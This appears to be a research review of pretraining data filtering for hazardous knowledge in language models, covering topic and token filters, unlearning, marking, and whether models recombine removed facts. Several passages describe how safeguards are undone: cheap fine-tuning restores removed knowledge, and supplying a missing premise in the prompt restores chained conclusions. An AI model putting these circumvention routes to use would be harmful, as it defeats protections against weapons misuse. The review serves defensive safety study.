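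Looped networks can therefore combine facts that comparable ordinary networks, trained on the same data, cannot. But an ordinary network in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* learned to do the same after the format of its training data changed. The evidence is strongest for small networks trained on invented symbols. Mu and Wang put the facts in the prompt, so their results provide little evidence about whether a looped language model would combine two facts left in a filtered corpus.

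Other designs add depth in different ways. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), depth grows only with the logarithm of the text's length in standard models but in direct proportion to it in recurrent ones. Filler text could therefore give a recurrent model many more sequential steps, if it learned to use them. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that refines a whole block of text over many rounds. Its depth bound is 28.6 times that of a similar Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret the intermediate rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can. That distinction matters for monitoring a model's reasoning but matters less for a filter, because the user gets the same final answer either way.

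### Whether reasoning training changes direct answers

Reinforcement learning makes models better at combining skills when they write out their reasoning, but it could also affect their immediate answers. Rewarding a correct conclusion that the model writes during training makes that conclusion more likely in future, and the model may store it as a single fact. Training may also strengthen recall of individual facts. These changes would increase the number of correct immediate answers without improving latent composition.

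There are reasons to expect reasoning training to have little effect on composition without written steps. In Balesni and colleagues' first experiment, Llama's immediate answers stayed at chance even when its fine-tuning data included worked examples with written steps. However, that experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. Allen-Zhu argues that skills missing at the end of pretraining can be hard to add later.

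*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a short period of reinforcement learning mainly brought out abilities the model already had. A small Qwen model got 29 maths problems wrong before the training and right afterwards, but the original model solved all of them when given up to 64 attempts at each. Much longer training produced a modest real gain. The model could write out steps for these problems, so the results don't show whether its answers without written steps changed. Comparing commercial models doesn't settle the question either, because each release differs from the last in many ways besides its reasoning training.

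Researchers could settle whether reasoning training improves latent composability by measuring it in the same model immediately before and after reinforcement learning. They would add pairs of synthetic facts to the pretraining data, placing the two facts of each pair in separate documents and never stating the conclusion. Some of the second facts should also appear as second hops in unrelated combinations, because that exposure may determine whether a model can use them. The reinforcement learning problems should involve none of these facts.

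Both versions would then answer the same questions immediately, with hidden reasoning switched off. The comparison should include only pairs of facts that both versions can recall individually, so that better recall isn't mistaken for better composition. A third version, given the same amount of further training on ordinary text, would show whether any gain came from the reasoning problems or from more training. With 1,000 questions, a rise from 20% to 25% would be more than twice the sampling error. Repeating the comparison at several model sizes, with the same pretraining data, would separate the effect of size from the effects of the changes in data and methods that normally come with a new model.

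## Filtering whole topics: methods, results and costs

As models improve, they may get better at combining the facts that an explicit-statement filter leaves in the data. A topic filter's effectiveness depends less on this ability, because the filter can remove the premises along with the conclusion. In the 1985 medical corpus, for example, a filter for Raynaud's disease would delete the reports on patients' blood, which a model would need to connect fish oil to the disease.

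However, the premises do not always belong to the same topic as the conclusion. Suppose a developer removes medicine and keeps biology. The filter would delete articles about lactose intolerance, a condition in which milk causes gas and cramps. A biology textbook would still explain that the enzyme lactase digests the sugar in milk, that many adults make little of it, and that gut bacteria produce gas from undigested sugar. Together, these facts imply much of what the filter removed. How well a topic filter prevents composition therefore depends on where the developer draws the boundary, and a wider boundary removes more useful knowledge.

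### A keyword list and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data to remove biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless material, as a proxy for the dangerous knowledge.

Their pipeline has two stages. In the first, a language model listed characteristic terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program searched every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stayed in the training data without further checks. In the second, a small language model that the researchers had trained as a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents selected which of the remaining documents to remove.

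Searching for words takes little computation, so the search can cover the whole corpus, and the classifier only has to process the documents that the search flags. The search flagged 8.42% of documents in the pretraining data. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train a model.

The second stage is useful because a rough filter for a rare topic removes mostly harmless text. If 10,000 documents in a million are about the topic, and a filter flags 95% of these and 5% of the others, it would remove 9,500 documents about the topic and 49,500 harmless ones. It would still miss 500 documents about the topic, which might be enough for a model to learn the facts that come up most often.

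O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier only in the second of two training phases. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialised material. In the first phase, they removed every document that the keyword search flagged. In the second phase, they again removed every flagged document for one filtered model, or 9.36% of the total. For another, they removed only the flagged documents that the classifier also rejected, or 4.96%. The classifier had therefore cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. If its judgments were right, filtering by keywords alone removed almost as many harmless documents as relevant ones.

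### Closed-book scores

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest of the four options, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers trained their unfiltered model only until it reached about 50%, so its score on the full set is weak evidence that it had much knowledge for a filter to remove.

They therefore built two stricter tests. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they used 1,076 questions and compared the probability the model gave to each answer separately, without ever showing it the options together.

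On the first test, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model but slightly better than models treated with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal states when it processes text from the domain it is meant to forget. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. All of these tests were closed-book.

The filter caused no apparent overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and text comprehension, or on high-school and college biology. But O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of these tests because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. The results therefore don't cover harmless knowledge of virology, where such a filter would probably do the most damage.

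The researchers also added deliberately false documents about the subject to the training data, hoping to make the removed knowledge even harder to recover. Fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models to exploit cues in the questions. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a filtered model has worked out any of the removed facts.

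### A smaller reduction at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered out documents on a wider forget domain, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several ways of scoring documents, from matching a list of names to prompting the large model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude classified a set of test documents most accurately but cost too much to run on a whole corpus, so they fine-tuned a much smaller model, which was nearly as accurate.

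They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples. At their chosen threshold, the filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the share of above-chance performance that remained was

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

The study's headline figure, a 33% relative reduction, comes from this. Performance did not fall significantly on any of the harmless tests, including chemistry and biology. More aggressive filtering mainly reduced performance in those two subjects.

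The filtered model still scored 5.8 percentage points above chance. Some of that margin may come from documents that the filter missed, some from cues in the questions, and some from facts the model could derive from harmless chemistry and biology. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and only the third involves combining harmless facts.

Chen and colleagues also found that an accurate classifier can still filter training data poorly. When they added Claude's judgment as a second check, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than the unfiltered model. They suggest this happened because real web documents differ from the test documents, which a language model had written. Developers therefore need to test a filter by training a model on the filtered data, as well as by measuring how accurately it sorts examples. Biderman says in Fortune's *Worried AI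 could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) that such experiments are rare in public research because they take so much time and money.

### Filtering individual tokens

When a useful page contains a bad paragraph, a filter that works on whole documents must either remove the page or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, partly because GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had learned some basic French from short phrases quoted in English documents. Such phrases make up too little of a page for a document filter to catch them without also removing a lot of English.

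They chose medicine as the forget domain and treated biology as the closest part of the retain domain. To label tokens, they started with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The procedure had four steps:

1. A language model described what each feature responded to, and another decided whether the description was medical. This left 600 reliable medical features.
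2. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features.
3. A neighbouring token also counted if it activated at least one of them. The program repeated this step until no more tokens qualified, so that it could label a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of only its last word.
4. Because this process was too expensive for a whole corpus, Rathi and Radford used its labels to train a much smaller classifier.

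The small classifier reads the text in both directions, since a word such as "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program depending on what comes before and after it. The researchers compared document filters with token filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same increase in error on medical text, token filtering worsened the model's predictions of biology text less than document filtering did.

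### Masking and removal

There are two ways to keep the model from learning a token that the classifier has labelled. Loss masking leaves the token in the text but excludes the model's prediction of it from the training loss. Removal also excludes the prediction, and replaces the token with a meaningless placeholder. Masking keeps sentences complete, which helps the model learn from the harmless words around the token.

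But masking may let the model learn about the material it was meant to miss. For example, a classifier might label only "aspirin" as medical in the sentence "After the volunteers took aspirin, their blood clotted more slowly". With masking, training never rewards the model for producing "aspirin", but reading the word still helps it predict that the blood clotted more slowly, so it can learn what aspirin does. If the word is removed instead, the model learns only that something slowed the clotting.

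The effect of masking a fact therefore depends on the fact's place in a chain. Masking can prevent a model from learning to name the hidden item, which the first hop of a question requires, but leave it able to start the second hop from that item. Rathi and Radford mention that models could form meaningful internal representations of masked tokens, citing *Connecting the Dots* and other work on out-of-context reasoning, but they did not test whether a model could use those representations for a second hop.

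In the largest models tested, restoring medical ability by fine-tuning took about four times as much text after removal as after masking, which fits the concern. The masked models may have kept more medical knowledge that fine-tuning could build on, but the experiment does not show what that knowledge was.

### How the effect changes with model size

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured each filter by its compute slowdown, which is how many times more computation a filtered model needs than an unfiltered one to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering.

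The 7,000-fold figure probably depends on extrapolation. Larger models were trained on proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters, and the largest model used about 870 times as much as the smallest. A model with a 7,000th of the largest one's computation would be well below the tested range. The difference between the two kinds of filter is still large, and other tests support it. On two sets of medical exam questions, models trained on filtered data scored close to chance. Token filtering also harmed the models' free-form answers to health questions much more than document filtering did. Outside medicine, token filtering caused only a slight loss in biology.

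Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models in a study of protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered models at predicting viral proteins, and this gap widened with model size. They were about as good at predicting other proteins.

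In both studies, performance on the forget domain still improved as the filtered models grew, but more slowly than in the unfiltered ones, so the gap widened. A developer who wants to keep an ability below a fixed level can't rely on this gap, because a large filtered model may do better than a small unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford also warn that much more capable models might learn a great deal from the few samples a filter misses, which could reverse the trend they found.

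The protein study also gives a rough idea of how much a model can infer about a forget domain from other data. On a benchmark of how mutations affect proteins, scaling the unfiltered model from the smallest size to the largest improved its predictions for viral proteins. The same scaling improved a filtered model's predictions 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), so the filtered model learned something from the remaining data about proteins it had never seen. All proteins obey the same chemistry, however, so this result is closer to generalising from similar examples than to combining separately stated facts.

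### Recovery by later training

Anyone with a model's parameters can train it on the subject that the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about that subject. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one such safeguard. This suggests that circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge, while the filtered models had never learned most of it.

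In absolute terms, the protection is modest against an attacker who has the right data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs less than $100 in computer time. In their own filtered models, fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, but even the largest model needed only about $80 of computer time.

The data may be harder to get than the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the documents and questions in the WMDP collections cost over $200,000 to make, though they were harmless stand-ins. An attacker might need expert help to collect dangerous material. Maiwald and colleagues attach the same condition to their estimate, and add that some people lack the skill to fine-tune a language model.

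It is less clear how resistance changes as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning text as a share of what they saw in pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. One likely reason is that Rathi and Radford increased the amount of pretraining text with model size, so the same amount of fine-tuning text would be a smaller share of it, while Maiwald and colleagues kept the amount of pretraining text the same.

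All three studies measured how hard it is to restore a whole subject. An attacker who wants a single conclusion might need to restore only one premise, if the model has already learned the others. That could take far less text than these experiments used. But the attacker would have to know which premise was missing, and models often have difficulty combining a fact added by fine-tuning with other facts unless they write out their reasoning.

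### The knowledge that a topic filter costs

These studies found little or no loss of useful knowledge on most tests, but the tests cover only part of what a model might need to know. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much data may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure. A virologist who works on vaccines would probably notice a loss that a college biology test doesn't detect.

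How much filtering harms a model's other abilities also depends on how cautious the developer is. Rathi and Radford found that even a few wrong labels made a filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything that looks even slightly suspicious, but in their experiments this lowered performance on all subjects. Filtering out premises as well would do more harm. To prevent a model from working out lactose intolerance, for example, the developer would have to delete basic facts about digestion.

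Developers could reduce what trusted users lose from filtering by giving them access to the removed knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a full version to trusted users. The developer could make the full version by training the filtered one further on the removed text, which costs much less than training a second model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest instead giving trusted users of a filtered model access to a database on the removed subject. Both ideas help only if the developer keeps control of the model, or at least of its full version.

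### Marking instead of removing

Another proposal leaves the unwanted knowledge in the model and teaches the model when to withhold it. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, put a special marker in front of hazardous sentences while they continued a model's pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them otherwise. Users never get the marker, so the model should refuse their hazardous questions.

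The table compares this method with two alternatives on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. The harmless questions cover biology, virology and subjects outside science.

| Method | Correct on WMDP-Bio | Correct on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Marking | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU, which scrambles stored knowledge | 22.9% | 72.7% |

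Scores below 25% are possible because refusals count as wrong. Refusal training alone blocked the most hazardous questions, but the model also began to refuse many harmless ones. Marking reduced this problem, but the marked model still refused 30% of harmless virology questions without answer options, compared with 48% after refusal training alone.

Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the material it has to refuse, so removing that material could make refusals worse. Their evidence is a moderate correlation (0.54) across 24 training runs between how much hazardous knowledge a model kept and how selectively it refused. Rathi and Radford's results seem to contradict this. When they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other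 questions.

The two experiments tested different distinctions, which may explain the disagreement. Rathi and Radford's harmless questions were general requests unrelated to medicine. Their filtered models could recognise medicine but had trouble telling its branches apart. Lee and colleagues' harmless questions were about virology, which is much closer to what the model had to refuse. A filtered model might therefore refuse a whole subject reliably but do poorly at refusing only the dangerous part of one.

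Marking doesn't prevent composition, because the model keeps both the premises and the conclusion. All of the protection comes from the model's refusals. Lee and colleagues designed the method for models that users can reach only through the developer's service, and they exclude attackers who have the parameters. They compared marking with refusal training and with methods that suppress knowledge in a trained model, but not with pretraining on filtered data. Their results therefore don't show whether marking or filtering loses more useful knowledge.

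### Filters as tools for censors

With a different list of keywords, a pipeline that filters out dangerous topics could remove a historical event or a political opinion. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who make models safer are also building tools for censorship, including data filtering. They cite a Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" information from training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. They also cite evidence that some Western models avoid certain subjects when users write in simplified Chinese, because state censorship has shaped much of the text available in it. State censorship can therefore affect models even when their developers never intended to filter political content.

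Pretraining filters are harder to misuse than most other methods, because only an organisation that can train a large model from scratch can apply them. But their effects are also harder for users to notice or undo. Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue, and recommend better auditing and competition between models from different developers. Auditing would require more openness than developers now offer. None of the companies whose filtering O'Brien and colleagues reviewed had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

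Models can sometimes infer facts that no training document states, so Ball and Hackemann go too far when they write that a model can't produce information absent from its pretraining data unless later training or the prompt supplies it. If a censor deletes every description of an event but leaves the surrounding dates, places and biographies, a model might still work out what happened. Deleting statements alone would then achieve less, which would give the censor a reason to remove whole topics.

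### Removed facts that other text implies

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering worked for scientific knowledge because a precise fact comes from only a small subset of documents, whereas a model can pick up a toxic style from many sources. This would explain why other researchers had mixed results with toxic language. A fact that other documents jointly imply would be an exception, and none of these studies tested whether a filtered model could derive such facts from the remaining text.

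Their scores can't show whether a filtered model can combine harmless facts into the removed conclusions, because they average over a whole subject. Most answers in a medical exam, such as the name of a particular drug, don't follow from anything in a biology textbook. A filtered model could get nearly all of these wrong and still work out why milk upsets some people. The models also had little chance to reason. O'Brien and colleagues did not train theirs to follow instructions and scored each answer without having the model write out its reasoning, and Rathi and Radford's largest model was very small by 2026 standards.

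A test could use the same harmless boundary between medicine and biology. Researchers would divide medical facts into those that follow from biology the filter keeps and those that are arbitrary, such as brand names. They would match the two groups so that the facts appear equally often in the unfiltered corpus and an unfiltered model answers questions about them equally accurately. They would then test a filtered model on both groups, with and without written reasoning steps. Better results on the facts that follow from biology would suggest that the model had derived them.

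Researchers would also need to search the remaining text for statements the filter missed, since conclusions that follow from biology are more likely to appear in biology articles. To check the source of any success, they could train another model without the biology passages that imply half of the derivable facts. If this model failed on that half but still succeeded on the other, the first model's success on that half would be due to the removed passages.

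## Supplying the missing fact when the model is used

A topic filter can keep premises out of the training data, but not out of what the model is given later. Users can type facts into the prompt, upload a document or let the model search the web, and any of these can supply a fact that the filter removed. This is situation (c) in the definition of a sufficient filter.

### A chain with its middle fact removed

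Answering "Where was the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* born?" requires three facts: John Lennon performed the song, he was married to Yoko Ono, and she was born in Tokyo. Suppose a developer removes everything that states or implies the marriage from the training data. The model still knows who performed *Imagine* and where Ono was born, but it can't connect the two, however many steps it writes out. If a user then adds the sentence "John Lennon married Yoko Ono in 1969" to the prompt, the model has all three facts again.

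How much the user has to know depends on where the fact comes from. A user who types the fact into the prompt must already know it, but one who uploads a biography of Lennon only has to pick the right book. If the model has a search tool, the user may not have to do either, because the model can detect that the name of Lennon's wife is missing and look it up. That search is easy because the missing relation is in the question. In Swanson's case, a model trained on nothing about Raynaud patients' blood would first have to guess that blood was worth searching for.

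The added sentence also makes the last step easier because Ono's name is now in the input, as it would be if the model had written it out. The model still has to identify Lennon from the song's title and connect him with the name in the sentence. A user can avoid that step too by asking where Yoko Ono was born.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the network

Models combine facts much more reliably when they can read them than when they have to recall them. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference using chains of real facts from Wikidata, a public database. The researchers tested three open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, which had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. In one version, the models relied on memory, and the researchers tested each model only on chains whose individual facts it knew. In the other, the prompt stated the facts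 among 16 decoy chains, using invented names so that the models couldn't rely on memory.

On questions that required two facts, all three models answered every question correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37–64% from memory. With four facts, none got more than 12% right from memory, while Kimi still got 81% right from the prompt. The true gap may be larger, because the models may have answered some questions from memory without combining the facts. The researchers excluded chains whose ends were directly linked in the database, but web pages could still mention both ends together.

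But facts in a prompt are not always easy to combine. When the same researchers listed the connections in a random network of 50–60 points, the three models could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, but could name a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. This is harder than following a chain, because each point has about three neighbours and the model has to rule out points that are only one step away.

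Balesni and colleagues suggest that prompts help because attention can reach both facts at once. A prompt also lets a model use a fact in either direction. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether Gemini could name fictional celebrities from their descriptions. It nearly always could when it had the text in its prompt, but almost never after ordinary fine-tuning. A pasted page may therefore help even if it only repeats a fact that the filter left in, because the model may have learned that fact in the wrong direction.

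*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared storing passages in extra parameters with putting the same passages in the prompt. Models did worse on multi-hop questions when the passages were only in parameters, though having them in both places helped.

This advantage applies to chains of facts, where one sentence in the prompt can restore a missing link. A single sentence can't replace thousands of deleted hints, however, and with the many weak hints in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuning on them worked better than putting them in a prompt.

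### The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use biology that the filter had removed, again with harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer from memory, but that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered the questions with and without the abstracts.

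Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had kept the models from learning the subject during training, but they could still use information about it in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal states on a subject, made models worse at these questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But no safeguard or combination of safeguards held up once the researchers had both trained the models further on the subject and supplied the abstract.

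Each abstract contained the whole answer, so the test measured reading comprehension. A model could pass by finding the sentence that matched the question, without using any biology from its training or combining separate facts. In the Lennon example, this would be like giving the model the sentence "The wife of the performer of *Imagine* was born in Tokyo." The test is also little evidence of how much a model would help someone. If a non-expert can easily answer the question from the abstract, that person doesn't need the model.

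Other methods applied after training also interfere with how a model reads its prompt. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) taught two models about invented authors, then applied six methods to remove that knowledge. All six made the models worse at answering from relevant facts supplied in the prompt. For the smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, the loss ranged from 15.5% to 100%, and one method left it repeating a meaningless syllable.

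Peng and colleagues regard this as a fault. A company may have to erase someone's personal records from a model, and that person may still want to paste the records in and ask about them. The researchers added a training term that rewards the model for answering as the original model did when the facts are in the prompt. Across three of the methods, this raised Gemma's average score from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1 when the facts were supplied, and hardly changed its recall without them.

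*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's output. Filtering training data only removes information, so it can't stop a model from repeating or using what a user shows it.

### Experiments that supplied only one link

A closer test of situation (c) puts one fact in the prompt and leaves the other in the network. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this with six ordinary, unfiltered models in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*. They first checked that a model knew a fact, for example that the earth is spherical. They then made up a fact to combine with it, "Z-man was born on earth", and asked for the shape of the planet Z-man was born on. The models could write out their reasoning, and "unknown" was one of the options.

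The models did far worse than when the prompt contained both facts. The table shows how often three of them chose "unknown" on questions about invented organisms.

| Model | One fact in the prompt | One fact, with an instruction to use their own knowledge | Both facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.9% | 26.9% | 8.1% |
| OpenAI o1 | 46.1% | 35.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.7% | 23.9% | 0.1% |

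The models tended to rely on the prompt for the whole answer instead of using facts from their training. A user could partly correct this by changing the prompt. With the instruction in the middle column, which said that the information in the prompt was not sufficient, GPT-4o and Llama chose "unknown" less than half as often. All of these models date from 2024, so the failure rates may not apply to current ones.

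Training can also teach a model to combine the two sources. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a small Qwen model learned some facts about invented people in training and received others in the prompt. The researchers trained it to answer questions from each source separately. It then correctly answered only 35% of the questions that needed both, even though it wrote out its steps and the questions used familiar sequences of relations. It correctly answered 24% when the questions used relations it had never seen in a training question.

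Reinforcement learning on 12,800 mixed questions nearly doubled the scores. Among questions the model missed both before and after this training, the share of mistakes that came from recalling a stored fact rose from 14% to 70%. If larger models behave the same way, reinforcement learning will make a supplied link more useful, and the main limit will be what the model has stored, which a filter can control.

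No published experiment appears to have given a filtered model exactly one missing fact. Researchers could test this harmlessly with invented songs, each with a performer, the performer's spouse and the spouse's home town. They would pretrain two models on text that spreads these facts over separate documents. The first model's data would lack only the marriages, while the second's would lack everything about the spouses, including their home towns, which a topic filter might remove.

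Both models would answer the three-fact questions with one of three additions to the prompt: the missing marriage, the marriage of an unrelated couple, or all three facts. The unrelated marriage would show how often a model guesses correctly, and the full set would show the best score it can reach. The share of the lost ability that one link restores would be

(score with the link − score with the unrelated marriage) / (score with all three facts − score with the unrelated marriage)

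Suppose the first model scored 77% with the link, 5% with the unrelated marriage and 95% with all three facts. The link would restore 72/90, or 80%, of the lost ability. If the second model scored 14%, 5% and 95%, the link would restore only 10%. That difference would mean that removing the surrounding facts protects against a user who has just one of them. The researchers should run the test with and without written steps.

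### The argument that removed knowledge returns

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect removal can't stop a model from using knowledge that a user supplies. They give examples but no experiments. In one, a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If a developer removes every trace of tigers, the model still has the concept of a cat, and it keeps "big" and "striped" because they also define zebras. A user can then describe a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The same applies to a model that never encountered tigers in training, so filtering doesn't avoid the problem.

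The argument assumes that models can use new information in a prompt and that the network still contains the facts underlying the removed concept. The open-book test supports the first assumption. Whether the second holds depends on the filter. An explicit-statement filter leaves "big" and "striped" in place, while a topic filter might remove them and damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

In this example, the user already knows what a tiger is. The model can add only what follows from the description. If it knows that cats hunt, for example, it can infer that tigers probably do too. It can't work out that tigers live in Asia, because none of the features imply it. Supplying a link restores the conclusions that depend on it, but not the rest of the deleted subject.

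Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to screen a model's inputs and outputs. They accept that such screening has limits, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. For example, the supplied link "John Lennon married Yoko Ono" contains no birthplace, so a screen for the forbidden conclusion would let it through. Screening the answer might work better, since the answer has to contain the conclusion.

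### How much a restored link helps

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use a search tool directly, so a model that relies on one probably adds little. This is convincing when the page states the answer, as in their test. It is less convincing when the page supplies only one of the facts needed and the person can't work out the rest. Anyone who learns that Lennon married Ono can look up her birthplace, but when the reasoning draws on several specialities, a reader may not be able to use a page that the model could. A model can also run many more searches, and read many more results, than most people would have time for.

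The model may also lack the surrounding expertise, since a topic filter removes much more than one fact. If a question needs five facts and the filter removed four, a user who supplies one leaves the model missing three. If a search tool had an independent 80% chance of finding each of the four, it would find them all only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A model that never learned a subject also may not know what to search for.

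Detkov and colleagues' results suggest that background knowledge helps even when the prompt contains every fact. On chains of six facts, their models answered 4–29% of questions correctly when the prompt used invented names and 36–71% when it used real ones. Some of that gain may come from memorised associations rather than understanding, but a filtered model would lack those associations too.

A user could try to supply the background by pasting a whole textbook into the prompt, but longer prompts can make a model perform worse. Partly for this reason, Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash only an eighth of the documents in their largest datasets. Newer models may handle long prompts better, and nobody seems to have measured how much of a filtered subject a model can learn from a prompt.

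A provider can also benefit from this weakness by using the database for trusted users that O'Brien and colleagues suggest. A vaccine researcher with access would get informed answers, while other users would have only the filtered model. This approach can restrict only information that is hard to find elsewhere, because anyone can paste a public page into the prompt.

Such a database would work poorly with circuit breaking, which stops a model from using text on the subject no matter who supplies it. The provider could give trusted users a copy of the model without that safeguard. Or it could add a term like the one from Peng and colleagues to the training, but then the model could also use the text when anyone else pasted it in.

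## Filters that target what the data implies

An implication-aware filter would delete just enough harmless text that the unwanted fact no longer follows from the rest. The aim is to keep more useful knowledge than a topic filter does, while removing premises that an explicit-statement filter leaves in place.

### The least-cost removal problem

Let *K* be the set of harmless facts in a corpus. Give each fact *k* a cost *c*(*k*), which is the useful knowledge lost by removing it. A derivation is a set of facts that together imply the unwanted fact *F*, and *D*₁ to *D*ₘ are all the derivations that *K* contains. The filter has to choose a set *R* of facts to remove that

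minimises Σ *c*(*k*) over all *k* in *R*, with *R* ∩ *D*ᵢ ≠ ∅ for every *i*

In words, *R* must contain at least one premise of every derivation, at the lowest total cost.

Suppose a developer wants to hide that Russ works in Showing, and measures cost by the number of useful pages lost. The corpus contains two derivations:

- Russ works at the Mill Theatre (30 pages), and the theatre is in Showing (20 pages).
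- Russ works at the Mill Theatre, and the theatre is next door to Showing's town hall (25 pages).

Both derivations use Russ's job, so removing that premise alone breaks them both and removes 30 pages. Removing the premise with fewer pages from each derivation would remove 45. If the town hall derivation is replaced with one that shares no premise with the other, in which Russ shares an office with Hay (40 pages) and Hay works in Showing (50 pages), the smallest removal that hides the fact is the theatre's location and the shared office, at 60 pages. That is twice as many pages as before, even though there are still only two derivations.

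A developer who stopped after removing the theatre's location would have removed 20 pages and still left the route through Hay. Breaking derivations generally achieves little until few remain. Suppose there are ten, and each independently gives a model a 30% chance of reaching *F*. With all ten intact, the model succeeds 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Breaking five lowers this only to 83%, and breaking nine still leaves 30%.

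A premise can itself be inferred from other text in the data. If some pages imply that Russ works at the Mill Theatre, the developer can't just delete the pages that say so, and has to treat his job as another unwanted fact.

Even with a complete list of derivations, it can be hard to find the set of premises that can be removed with the least loss. Forty premises have about a trillion possible subsets, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every large problem of this kind. The problem is easy if every derivation is a chain of facts linking the same two things. The facts then form a network, and standard algorithms can quickly find the best set to remove, called a minimum cut.

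### Deleting a fact from a trained model

Researchers have mostly studied this problem in unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model after training. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, asked whether someone could deduce a deleted fact from the facts a model retained. In their invented data, the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross follows from two others, that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and that he is Wyatt's father.

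A method deeply unlearns *F* if *F* cannot be derived from the remaining facts under a given set of rules. A set of deletions is minimal if it achieves this and no smaller part of it would. A minimal set can still be larger than another set that works. In the Mill Theatre example, the theatre's location and its position next to the town hall form a minimal set, although removing Russ's job alone would be enough. For more than half the facts in their data, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

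The researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. They fine-tuned four models on the facts and tried to remove 55 of them, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. Recall was the share of a minimal set that the method removed from the model, using whichever set gave the highest share. Accuracy was the share of all other facts that remained.

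No method reached 0.8 on both accuracy and recall. The best average accuracy with recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, which means losing roughly 160 of the 700 facts to hide one. This was difficult partly because hiding a single relationship could require deleting more than ten facts.

However, Wu and colleagues trained the models to forget only the target fact, so any premises that disappeared did so as a side effect. The experiment therefore shows that deleting a conclusion does not reliably delete the premises that imply it, but not how well a method would work if given a list of the right premises. It also measured what could be deduced with the rules, and a model that keeps both premises may still fail to combine them in an immediate answer.

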